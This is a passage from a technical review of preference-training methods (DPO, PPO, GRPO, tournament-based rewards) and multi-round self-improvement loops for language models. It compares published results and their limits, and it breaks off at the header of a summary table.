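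DPO also lowers the probability of the losing answer, so the model learns what to avoid. If both answers open with the same sentence, that sentence cancels out of the loss, and training acts only on what follows. But DPO can also reinforce differences that didn't decide the battle. For example, the judge may have preferred the physics in the opponent's answer, but if the answers also differed in headings, length and tone, DPO reinforces those differences too. Both answers are usually fixed before training begins, so DPO can keep lowering the probability of a losing answer after the model has stopped writing anything like it, which does little good.

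PPO scores new answers as the model changes, so it can correct mistakes that appear only after earlier updates. But the judge doesn't evaluate those answers, so if the reward model scores them wrongly, there are no new verdicts to correct it. PPO is also slower, because the model must write answers during training.

### Imitating the judge can match learning from its verdicts

In early 2024, many developers used GPT-3.5 to write their SFT answers and the stronger GPT-4 to make their preference judgments. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked whether the improvement that followed was due to the judgments, since GPT-4 could also have written the SFT answers.

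One experiment used about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT to fine-tune pretrained models from several families, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. One version of each model went through SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of the prompts, then DPO on GPT-4's verdicts for the rest. Another version went through SFT alone, on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers to 805 test prompts with those of an older OpenAI model. This setup favored DPO because GPT-4 judged answers in both DPO training and the test, using the same instructions.

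Adding DPO on GPT-4's verdicts after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers could raise the win rate by more than 10 percentage points, although Llama 7B gained much less. But SFT alone on GPT-4's answers did as well as this two-stage training, or better, for every base model. When GPT-4 both wrote the SFT answers and judged the pairs, DPO added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4.

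Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a simulation that has only 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile of quality, and the student's around the 40th. Copying the teacher gave a higher average reward than training the student on ranked pairs of its own answers, because those pairs contained hardly any good answers to reinforce. Training on ranked pairs could do better if the student sometimes wrote answers better than the teacher's usual ones.

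Changing the pretrained model shifted the win rate by more than 20 points, while changing which model supplied the student's answer in each training pair shifted it by less than 3. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% when trained on pairs containing its own answers and 68.5% on pairs containing Llama 7B's. Llama 7B reached 45.0% with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's.

These results make Arena Learning's 70-point gain from DPO a little surprising. Its judge, Llama-3-70B, was rated only 20 points above its best usual opponent, Command R+, so the judge was hardly stronger than the teacher. Much of the gain may have come from the model still learning to imitate its opponents, which had written most of the winning answers. The model had also seen fewer than 25,000 SFT examples before DPO, so it may have had more to learn from imitation. To test this explanation, Luo and colleagues would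 have had to run a second round of SFT on the prompts they used for DPO.

### DPO and PPO on the same preference pairs

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods using the same data and starting model, Tülu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 that had already gone through SFT. They trained it on five sets of preference pairs, with at most 60,908 pairs in each, and used the same prompts for the new answers generated during PPO.

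PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets when averaged over 11 benchmarks, but only by 0.1 to 1.2 points on a 100-point scale. It was better at coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), and worse at truthfulness (by 2.5).

The choice of preference data mattered much more. Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 datasets, and the resulting models' average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 for the starting model. The best dataset was UltraFeedback, in which an AI judge had scored each answer on several qualities. The worst was a set of human votes from Chatbot Arena, and training on it cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. They suspect that the Arena's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. These results give developers a reason to simulate an arena with AI verdicts, although the datasets also differed in their prompts and answers.

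Training on each of the 14 datasets changed the MMLU exam score by less than a point. This kind of preference training seems to change how a model answers much more than what it knows.

Better reward models did little to raise the PPO-trained model's average score. Enlarging the reward model from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters raised the trained model's accuracy on grade-school math from 53% to 58%, but its overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. Training a 13B reward model on more varied data raised its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the model trained with it had a slightly lower overall average of 61.6.

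### Fresh answers mattered more than the choice of algorithm

PPO always trains on newly written answers, so Ivison and colleagues' comparison can't show whether its small lead came from the algorithm or from the fresh data. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated the two by running DPO on answers from more and less recent copies of the model. In offline DPO, the model writes all the training answers before training starts. In online DPO, it writes new ones before every update. They also tested settings between these two, in which they replaced the copy that writes the answers with the current model every 5, 10 or 100 updates.

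They also tested group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO now common in training reasoning models. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and calculates each answer's advantage as its score minus the group's average. This avoids the extra network that PPO usually needs to estimate the advantage.

Every run started from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For math, a program checked the final answers. For open-ended requests, the researchers used 1,000 prompts from real conversations and scored the answers with a reward model. For DPO, they paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. The AlpacaEval columns below give length-controlled win rates under two different judges.

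| Training | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 as judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 39.4% |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9% | – | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% | 61.1% |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | – | 78.7% | 58.5% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 59.1% |

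Online DPO beat offline DPO by a wide margin on open-ended requests and by 5 points on math. The differences between online DPO and GRPO were smaller. On math, generating new answers every 100 updates worked as well as generating them at every update. Offline DPO also trained on the target model's own answers, so its disadvantage came from the age of those answers and not from another model's style.

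Offline DPO came well behind under both judges, but the size of the measured gains differed. Online DPO improved on the starting model by 56 points with GPT-4 as the judge and by 31 with GPT-4o.

Arena Learning's DPO stage was offline in this sense, because its battles ended before training began. Refreshing the target model's answers partway through might have raised the stage's gain above 70 points, but it would have required more battles. However, Lanchantin and colleagues did not use stronger opponents' answers, so their results don't show how much refreshing helps when most of the winning answers come from other models.

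Training on a model's fresh answers helps little if the model never writes a good one. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) compares the methods on a narrow skill, answering from a supplied text even when it contradicts what the model learned in pretraining. In models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, GRPO brought small gains, SFT moderate ones and DPO the largest. The GRPO training did work, since the same runs raised the 1.5B model's score on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, from 0.44 to 0.56. But before training, the model seldom gave the answer in the supplied text, so GRPO had few such answers to reward, the same problem that Sharma and colleagues showed in simulation.

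*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) tests 20 variants of DPO under identical conditions and finds that the rankings of training methods reverse between smaller and larger models. At 1.5 billion parameters, a GRPO-style method beat DPO by 8.9 percentage points. Results from 7B and 13B models are therefore a poor guide to which method would do best on a much larger one.

### ArenaRL: a knockout tournament at every update

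Developers still use Arena Learning's sequence of stages, sometimes with GRPO in place of PPO. In *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting which texts a model has trained on, the open model Olmo 3 goes through SFT, DPO and GRPO, each starting from the model the previous stage produced.

GRPO needs scores that separate the answers in a group. An AI judge that grades each answer alone may give all the good ones nearly the same score. The paper on Alibaba's *ArenaRL* method (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores bunched between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. Repeated scores for the same answer varied about as much as scores for different answers. GRPO usually divides by the spread of scores within the group, so a narrow spread magnifies this noise.

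ArenaRL replaces the separate scores with a ranking. The target model competes only against itself, and the tournament takes place before each update. For a group of eight answers, it works as follows:

1. The target model writes one answer by always choosing the most probable next token. It writes the other seven by random sampling, which makes them more varied.
2. The judge compares each of the seven with the first answer, which serves as a common yardstick. It scores each pair in both orders, taking into account the reasoning, the use of tools such as map searches, and the final answer.
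3. A program sorts all eight by these scores. The yardstick answer's score is its average over its seven comparisons.
4. The program draws up a knockout bracket in which the top seed meets the bottom seed, the second meets the seventh, and so on. This keeps the likely best answers from eliminating each other early. The judge decides each match, and the loser drops out.
5. The final ranking depends on how far each answer advanced. Scores from its matches break ties between answers that went out at the same point.
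6. The program converts ranks into rewards, and training continues as in GRPO, with clipping and a KL penalty.

With $N$ answers and the best one ranked 0, the reward and the advantage are

$$r_i = 1-\frac{\text{rank}_i}{N-1}, \qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The rewards are always evenly spaced from 1 down to 0. In a group of eight, the winner's advantage is about +1.5 and the last answer's about −1.5, even if the judge could barely tell them apart. The ranking therefore prevents scores from bunching, but it also turns a group of equally good answers into a full-strength training signal. A wrong call in a close match counts as much as a right call in a clear one.

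With eight answers, the tournament takes 14 comparisons, 7 for seeding and 7 for the bracket, while comparing every pair would take 28. With sixteen answers, the tournament takes 30 comparisons instead of 120. Zhang and colleagues tested several formats on Open-Travel, their own set of 250 travel-planning tasks, using an 8B model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Two AI judges compared the model's plans with reference plans from strong commercial models.

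| Ranking method, eight answers per group | Comparisons | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 16.4% |
| Yardstick comparisons only | 7 | 27.8% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout did about as well as full pairwise comparison with half the computation. Its 2.3-point lead over the unseeded double-elimination format is too small to mean much on 250 tasks. Larger groups helped more than a better format, with the win rate rising from 20.8% with two answers per group to 32.5% with eight and 41.8% with sixteen.

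With sixteen answers, ArenaRL far outperformed GRPO with separate scores, which stayed at 16.4%, no better than the SFT model. On Open-DeepResearch, a set of 100 research tasks, ArenaRL won 64.3% of its comparisons and GRPO 25.2%. These win rates cover only tasks on which the model produced a valid answer, which ArenaRL did on 99 tasks and GRPO on 17. GRPO's win rate is therefore based on very few answers, and much of ArenaRL's advantage came from finishing more tasks. On three writing benchmarks, ArenaRL's lead was smaller, with an average of 80.3 against GRPO's 73.6.

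However, the comparison between ArenaRL and GRPO changed more than the scoring format. ArenaRL's judge received the reasoning and tool calls as well as the final answer, while the judge for the GRPO runs received only the answer. The judges in the final test also scored the reasoning, so ArenaRL's training was closer to the test. Qwen3-Max was also both the training judge and one of the two test judges. Human raters agreed with the AI evaluations 73.9% of the time, so the whole gain is unlikely to be an artifact, but its size remains uncertain.

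Zhang and colleagues also tried skipping their SFT stage and applying ArenaRL directly to Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had already post-trained for general use. On the part of Open-Travel about finding nearby places, the model's win rate rose from 0 to a peak of 71% after 160 updates. The version trained with SFT before ArenaRL scored 66.1% on the same part. SFT on worked examples was therefore not essential for this task, although picking the peak of a training curve overstates the result.

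### Tournament-GRPO: repeated draws instead of seeding

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drops the yardstick answer and the seeding. It shuffles the answers, runs a knockout tournament, and repeats both steps. An answer earns a point for every match it wins, and a program rescales the totals so that the best answer in the group gets 1 and the worst gets 0. A bad draw matters less because each tournament has a new draw. In another version, the judge sees four answers at a time and picks two to advance.

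Their experiment isolates the scoring format better than Zhang and colleagues' does. All the methods used the same target model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct), training prompts, judge and number of answers per prompt (eight), but differed in how they turned the judge's feedback into rewards. The table gives scores after 600 updates on Deep Research Bench, a set of long research tasks. The tournament scores are for the two-answer version.

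| Reward from the judge | Judge calls per prompt | Training time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores (average of five methods) | 8 | 11 hours | 39.0 |
| Every pair | 28 | 89 hours | 46.3 |
| 1 tournament | 7 | 60 hours | 42.4 |
| 2 tournaments | 14 | 63 hours | 51.0 |
| 3 tournaments | 21 | 68 hours | 52.3 |
| 4 tournaments | 28 | 73 hours | 46.3 |

Comparing answers worked better than scoring them separately, but training took at least five times as long. The number of tournaments had no consistent effect. The model trained with three tournaments scored highest after 600 updates, but by 1,100 updates it had fallen to 47.8, while the model trained with four had risen to 55.0. Yang and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

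The headline result depends on the choice of tournament setting. After 1,100 updates, the best of ten settings scored 55.1, compared with 50.7 for the best rival, GDPO, which scores answers separately on each criterion. Six of the ten settings beat GDPO, and the average across all ten was 51.8. A developer who had to choose a setting in advance should expect a lead closer to 1 point than to 4.

Yang and colleagues checked whether the models had merely learned the training judge's preferences by having a different model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, grade the versions trained for 600 updates. All four tournament models in the table still beat full pairwise comparison, scoring 38.6 to 43.1 against 35.5. But the new judge scored four tournaments above three, reversing the training judge's order. Both judges come from the Qwen family and may share preferences. On HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark,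 the tournament models scored 51.1 to 52.5, compared with 51.7 for full pairwise comparison and at most 50.6 for separate scores. Comparing answers still helped a little on this benchmark, but tournaments and full pairwise comparison performed about equally.

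## Gains per round in loops without stronger opponents

The Arena Learning models learned mostly from stronger opponents' answers. A model that trains on its own answers can also improve for several rounds. However, the AI-judged loops described here ran for only two to four rounds, and several ended while scores were still rising. In the longer runs, which used other kinds of reward, performance peaked early and then declined.

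Researchers often call such loops self-improvement, but the term is loose. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri et al., 2026) defines it as repeated improvement without continuous human supervision, a definition that allows teacher models, reward models and outside graders.

### One model as writer and judge

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) started with SFT of Meta's pretrained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging, in which a model explains and scores an answer. They kept a judging example only if its scores ranked the answers in the same order as human raters had.

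In each round, a fixed chat model wrote new prompts. The target model wrote four answers to each prompt and scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a preference pair, and DPO trained the model on 3,964 such pairs in the first round and 6,942 in the second. Each round continued from the previous round's model, whereas Arena Learning restarted from the pretrained one. (Yuan and colleagues count the SFT step as their first iteration, so their third iteration is the second round here.)

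| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench | Judge's agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 9.9% | 6.78 | 78.7% |
| Round 1 | 15.4% | 7.01 | 80.4% |
| Round 2 | 20.4% | 7.25 | 81.7% |

The second round raised the win rate by 5.1 points, almost as much as the first (5.4). The model also became a slightly better judge, although neither round included new judging examples. But the win rates are not corrected for length, and the average answer grew to 2.3 times its original length, so part of the gain may come from the test judge's bias toward long answers. In a small blind check on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves preferred the later models' answers more often.

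The loop relied partly on an outside judge. Every 200 updates, Yuan and colleagues had Claude 2 compare the model's answers with those of the previous saved copy. They used the results to decide when to stop training, which helped protect each round from overtraining.

Yuan and colleagues also tried adding only the high-scoring answers to the training data, but this did not help. Without a stronger opponent's answers to imitate, the model needed the contrast between its own good and bad answers. The win rate hardly improved on math and logical reasoning, and they concluded that their training mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had.

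### Training the judge as well

Yuan and colleagues' loop trained the model to write better answers but did not directly train it to judge them. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University, adds training for judgment. The model scores each of its answers 11 times. For each prompt, the researchers take the answer whose scores varied most and have the same model compare pairs of its judgments of that answer, in both orders. They compute an Elo score for each judgment from these comparisons and use the best and worst judgments as a DPO pair. The loop uses no human labels after the initial SFT.

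The researchers ran four rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with 5,000 prompts sampled from a pool of 20,000. They compared the results with those of a self-rewarding loop that trained the model only to answer. Both loops selected the shorter answer when scores were close.

| Round | AlpacaEval, answers only | AlpacaEval, answers and judge | Arena-Hard, answers only | Arena-Hard, answers and judge | Agreement with humans, answers only | Agreement with humans, answers and judge |
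|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 25.5% | 25.5% | 24.2% | 24.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 23.2% | 25.1% | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 26.3% | 27.4% | 64.1% | 66.6% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 28.2% | 27.6% | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 27.3% | 29.1% | 61.5% | 63.0% |

With judge training, the four rounds raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate by 2.4, 4.8, 2.8 and 4.0 points, with no sign of slowing. Without it, gains had almost stopped by the fourth round. The Arena-Hard scores have an error of about 2 points either way, so they support an overall rise but can't confirm the gain from any single round.

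The judge's agreement with human rankings peaked in round two, the last round in which the researchers trained it, and ended at 63.0%. The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 62.8%. After four rounds, the model's responses scored much higher, but its judging was about the same by this measure. The test set had only 190 prompts, so some of the movement between rounds may be chance.

The researchers stopped training the judge after round two because the model's comparisons of judgments had become badly biased. When two judgments gave an answer different scores, the model preferred the higher one 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. When the scores were equal, its preference for whichever judgment came first rose from 48% to 88%. The biases grew this quickly because the model was producing the data that trained its own judgment. The judge's average score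 for answers from the original model also rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, which left less room to separate good answers from better ones.

An outside judge would not necessarily have done better. When the researchers used Starling-RM-34B, a much larger reward model, to choose the answer pairs, the first round ended at 24.6%, compared with 27.9% using the model's own judgments. They suspect that Starling favored long answers.

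### A third round that undid most of the gains

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, found a clear reversal. Their method, DICE, needs no judging instructions. It uses the link between rewards and probabilities on which DPO rests, and scores an answer by

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)}-\alpha|y|$$

where $\pi_{t-1}$ is the current model, $\pi_{t-2}$ is the model one round earlier, and $\alpha|y|$ is a penalty for length. An answer scores well if the last round of training made it more likely. Each round therefore pushes the model further in the direction of the previous one, including any wrong turn. As a counterweight, Chen and colleagues mixed in preference pairs from the model's earlier training data.

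They tested a version of Llama-3-8B and the Mistral-based Zephyr-7B, both already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. For comparison, they ran a loop in which each model scored its own answers from written instructions, as in Self-Rewarding. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Round | Llama, AI judge | Llama, DICE | Zephyr, AI judge | Zephyr, DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
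| Start | 18.2% | 18.2% | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| 1 | 20.3% | 25.1% | 15.4% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 21.8% | 27.6% | 14.1% | 20.7% |
| 3 | 16.9% | 20.6% | 14.0% | 14.0% |

DICE lost about 7 points on both models in its third round, roughly three-quarters or more of what it had gained. The Llama model trained on AI judgments ended below its starting score. Both ways of scoring failed in the same round on Llama, so the cause is probably something they had in common.

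Chen and colleagues suggest that the prompts were the cause. Every round used the same set of about 10,000, drawn from the dataset on which both models had already trained. But they did not test this explanation by rerunning the loop with new prompts. The runs also shared other settings, such as 300 updates per round and a value of $\beta$ chosen from first-round results, which may suit the first round but be too aggressive by the third.

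Another of their experiments shows that repetition can lower a model's score. Continuing DPO on a fixed set of old pairs raised Zephyr's score from 12.7% to 13.4% in the first round, then cut it to 5.0% in the second. Llama's score rose from 20.2% to 21.0% under the same treatment. However, this experiment repeated the answers as well as the prompts.

They also describe a limit of about three iterations as a known problem and cite Self-Rewarding as an example. Self-Rewarding is weak evidence for such a limit, because its scores were still rising when Yuan and colleagues stopped.

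### Whether fresh prompts prevent the reversal

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, used 50,000 new prompts in each of four rounds. Their method, SynPO, trains one copy of the model to write prompts from three keywords, then gives it keywords drawn from random web text. Another copy learns from 18,000 GPT-4 Turbo answers to rewrite the target model's answers so that they resemble GPT-4 Turbo's. In each preference pair, the rewritten answer is chosen and the initial model's answer is rejected. A reward model removes pairs whose answers are close in quality. Training uses SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. As in Arena Learning, the data accumulate and every round restarts from the initial model.

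| Round | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.4% | 2.7% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 10.6% | 11.6% | 13.3% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 23.4% | 24.6% | 25.7% | 20.8% |
| 3 | 28.6% | 32.5% | 31.7% | 24.1% |
| 4 | 32.1% | 31.4% | 34.0% | 22.8% |

The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose in every round. On the harder prompts of Arena-Hard, both models peaked in round three and then fell by about a point. This looks more like a plateau than the reversal in DICE.

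Much of the gain came from GPT-4 Turbo's 18,000 answers. SFT on them alone took Llama to 20.1% on AlpacaEval, and preference training on them took it to 24.6%, the best result from using the seed data directly. The four rounds of synthetic prompts and rewriting added 7.5 points beyond that, out of a total gain of 26.7 points.

Dong and colleagues also ran two simpler loops for four rounds each. In one, Llama wrote five answers per prompt and an outside reward model picked the best and worst. Llama's AlpacaEval score rose from 5.4% to 7.2%, 7.7%, 13.8% and 14.2% over the four rounds. The other loop, a version of Self-Rewarding that started with GPT-4 Turbo's answers, rose from 20.1% after its first round to 24.8% after its fourth. Scores didn't fall in either loop, but they stayed well below SynPO's final score.

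The evidence so far fits the idea that fresh prompts help. Self-Rewarding, Meta-Rewarding, SynPO and Arena Learning all changed their prompts between rounds, and none had a reversal like the one in DICE. SynPO is a poor test because it also restarts from the initial model and brings in a stronger model's style. Meta-Rewarding is a closer match to DICE, since it used a model of the same size and family, relied on that model's own verdicts and kept training it from round to round. But it used about half as many prompts per round and chose among saved copies of the model at the end of each round. From the third round on, it kept the copy from the second of ten passes over the data, and stopping that early may have mattered as much as the new prompts. A direct test would repeat DICE's third round with new prompts and change nothing else.

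### Judging one reasoning step at a time

In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to make self-judging work for math, where Yuan and colleagues' method had achieved little. They argue that a model can't reliably score a long solution as a whole but can compare two versions of the next step. In a check with GPT-4o, agreement with human judgments was 0.88 for comparing steps and 0.32 for scoring whole solutions. The gap overstates the advantage of comparing steps, because random guessing is right half the time with two options and much less often with a range of scores.

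Zhang and colleagues' model writes six candidates for the next step, compares every pair and continues the solution from the winner. The best and worst candidates become a DPO pair. The team began with SFT on worked solutions and judging examples, then ran three rounds on 400, 800 and 1,200 math questions. They compared this method with one that scores whole answers, using two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math. The table gives average accuracy on six math tests.

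| Model and judging method | After SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, whole answers | 51.9% | 50.2% | 51.1% | 53.1% |
| 7B, single steps | 51.3% | 53.8% | 54.2% | 55.7% |
| 72B, whole answers | 57.1% | 58.7% | 58.5% | 55.8% |
| 72B, single steps | 55.9% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 60.6% |

These tests have fixed answers, so a judge's preferences can't inflate the gains. But the averages are noisy, because two of the six tests are competitions with only 30 and 40 problems. The 72B model trained on whole answers fell from 58.5% to 55.8% because it solved two fewer problems on one competition and four fewer on the other, while its average on the four larger tests rose slightly. This apparent reversal is therefore much weaker evidence than the one in DICE.

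On the four larger tests alone, judging single steps still had a modest advantage over judging whole answers. Three rounds of judging single steps added 2.6 points for the 7B model and 1.3 for the 72B model, while judging whole answers added 0.9 and 0.2.

The loop also changed how the models split their solutions into steps. On the MATH benchmark, the 72B model's solutions went from 8.4 steps to 5.5, while the average step grew by more than half, so total length hardly changed. A longer step gets further toward the answer, which may help it win comparisons. If the trend continued, judging single steps would become more like judging whole answers, and the method would lose its main advantage.

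### Fifteen rounds of training on majority votes

Evidence about what happens after the fourth round has to come from outside these AI-judged loops. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base. In this method, one copy of the model writes math questions and another answers each question several times. The most frequent answer counts as correct, and GRPO rewards answers that match it. The question writer earns the highest reward when about half of the answers agree, which encourages questions of medium difficulty.

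A program can easily compare the final answers, but the training uses no answer key, so it also rewards the model's most common mistakes. Wang and colleagues then tested the model on 500 MATH problems with known answers.

| Round | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in eight | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
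| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

A developer who stopped after four rounds would have seen only improvement, but by round 15 accuracy was 14 points below its peak. The fall in the third column means the model could no longer solve some problems within eight attempts. Training that only made the model more consistent could have reduced variety without causing that fall.

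Wang and colleagues found the same rise, plateau and decline in all six self-training methods they ran for 15 rounds, and again with a Llama model and on a coding task. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be specific to R-Zero, although these methods do not use the same kind of verdicts as the AI-judged loops.

To detect the turning point, they train a small language model on each round's questions and answers and measure how much worse it predicts the next round's. They call the difference learnable information gain. If the small model fits the earlier round exactly, the gain is

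$$C_t=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_t}[-\log p_{t-1}(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{t-1}}[-\log p_{t-1}(x)]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,p_{t-1})+H(p_t)-H(p_{t-1})$$

where $p_{t-1}$ and $p_t$ are the distributions of text in the two rounds and $H$ is entropy, a measure of variety. A gain near zero can mean that the new data repeat the old. It can also mean that the data changed but became less varied by an equal amount. The measure can't tell these cases apart, or tell a useful narrowing toward correct answers from a harmful one.

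The gain per round still worked well as a warning that accuracy would soon peak. In the R-Zero run, the gain reached zero in round three, one round before the peak. Across the six methods, it fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping training after two consecutive rounds below that threshold raised average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, less than a percentage point below the average for each model's best saved copy. The rule needs no test questions with known answers.

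The full remedy, ATRI, also gives more weight to training examples the small model finds unfamiliar. On seven math tests, the average score was 50.2% with neither measure, 51.3% with weighting alone, 52.5% with stopping alone and 53.6% with both. Adding outside problems that resembled the model's failures raised the average to 55.7%. That last gain fits the explanation that a closed loop runs out of things to learn from its own output.

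### Collapse with a program as the grader

Wrong majority votes could explain some of R-Zero's decline, but Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, found a collapse even when the reward came from running the model's code and checking the results. Lin trained Qwen-2.5 models on programming problems with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method that makes rewarded answers more likely, without PPO's clipping. In one long run, the 7B model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 updates, then fell to nearly zero by update 200, even though the type of problem and the grader stayed the same.

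Lin then split training into ten consecutive campaigns of 20 updates. On average, the 7B model's success rate peaked at 34% within a campaign and ended at 17%. This comparison exaggerates the decline, since the highest of 20 noisy readings will usually exceed the last even if the model doesn't get worse. The fall to nearly zero in the long run is harder to explain as noise.

A KL penalty did not prevent the collapse. In three campaigns of 50 updates, the model ended at 6%, 75% and 22% without a penalty, and at 7%, 10% and 8% with a fixed one. Lin attributes this to each campaign using the previous campaign's damaged model as its reference, so that the penalty kept the new model close to the damaged one. That can explain the later collapses but not the one in the first campaign.

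Lin tested several remedies on the 7B model over the ten short campaigns:

| Remedy | Runs | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 11.8% |
| Checking after each campaign whether to continue, shorten or restart training (CARE) | 5 | 13.8% |
| GRPO in place of REINFORCE | 5 | 20.7% |
| Stopping soon after the expected peak and continuing from the best copy | 3 | 22.2% |
| GRPO with early stopping | 3 | 17.0% |

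Early stopping and GRPO each helped, but combining them did worse on average because one of the three combined runs fell to zero in the last campaign. GRPO reduced the damage carried from one campaign to the next, but the average drop within a campaign stayed about the same. Checking only after each campaign came too late for the 7B model, though it raised a 3B model's final score from 4.9% to 9.5%.

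The collapse during training is well documented, but it is unclear whether the 7B model ended up better or worse than it began. Lin reports a score of 25.0% for the untrained model and 12.3% after five campaigns without a remedy, but a separate evaluation of the final models gives that same trained model 41.5%. Both evaluations used Python problems held out from training.

Lanchantin and colleagues achieved gains on math with checkable rewards, so such rewards do not always lead to collapse. But Lin's result shows that an accurate grader is not enough to keep a loop stable, and that the number of updates can matter more than the number of rounds.

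### Losses that the target score misses

The target score can also keep rising while other abilities decline, a pattern Wu and colleagues named self-improvement reversal in 2024. According to Lin's summary, repeated rounds of SFT, DPO or both raised their models' success on the first attempt, but the answers became less varied and the models did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problems. Training also favored easier problems over harder ones.

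Self-Rewarding shows a mild case. The model's AlpacaEval win rate doubled in two rounds, but its scores on most tests with fixed answers fell:

| Test | After SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 85.0 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
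| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.4 |

Four of the five test scores fell in both rounds. No single loss is large, but a loss of 2 points per round would add up in a longer loop. Yuan and colleagues describe performance on these tests as roughly unchanged, and suggest that the prompts had little to do with the skills the tests measure.

SynPO had mixed effects. The average score on six fixed-answer tests rose by 3.2 points for Mistral and 5.0 for Llama. However, TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, accounted for 2.6 and 3.1 of those points, and the seed prompts came from a collection that includes TruthfulQA questions. Mistral's score on GSM8K fell from 34.7 to 25.3 by the third round and recovered only to 31.1 in the fourth, while its AlpacaEval win rate rose fivefold. Llama's GSM8K score rose from 51.9 to 55.7. Dong and colleagues attribute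 the difference to the reward models that filtered the data, since Llama's was larger and better at removing wrong answers. If they are right, a better reward model could have prevented Mistral's loss.

Variety is harder to monitor because the result depends on what is counted. In the R-Zero run, Wang and colleagues found that standard measures based on word sequences rose and fell without predicting the decline in accuracy. The number of different ways of solving a problem clearly fell, but mostly after accuracy had peaked. Between rounds three and four, when accuracy was still rising, the number of different correct solutions per problem fell by only 3%. Lin also describes a more extreme case from earlier research, in which reasoning models trained for a long time on their own most frequent answers began to ignore the question and give one fixed answer.

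### How many rounds helped

The table below gives the last round in which each loop beat all its earlier scores. Where that number equals the number of rounds run, the loop was still improving when the experiment ended, so the experiment can't show how many more rounds would have helped. The AI-judged loops were all short, and the two long loops used majority votes or code tests instead, so the table can't show whether AI judging makes a late decline more or less likely.

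| Loop | Judge or reward | Source of the preferred answers | Prompts | Rounds run | Round of the last gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
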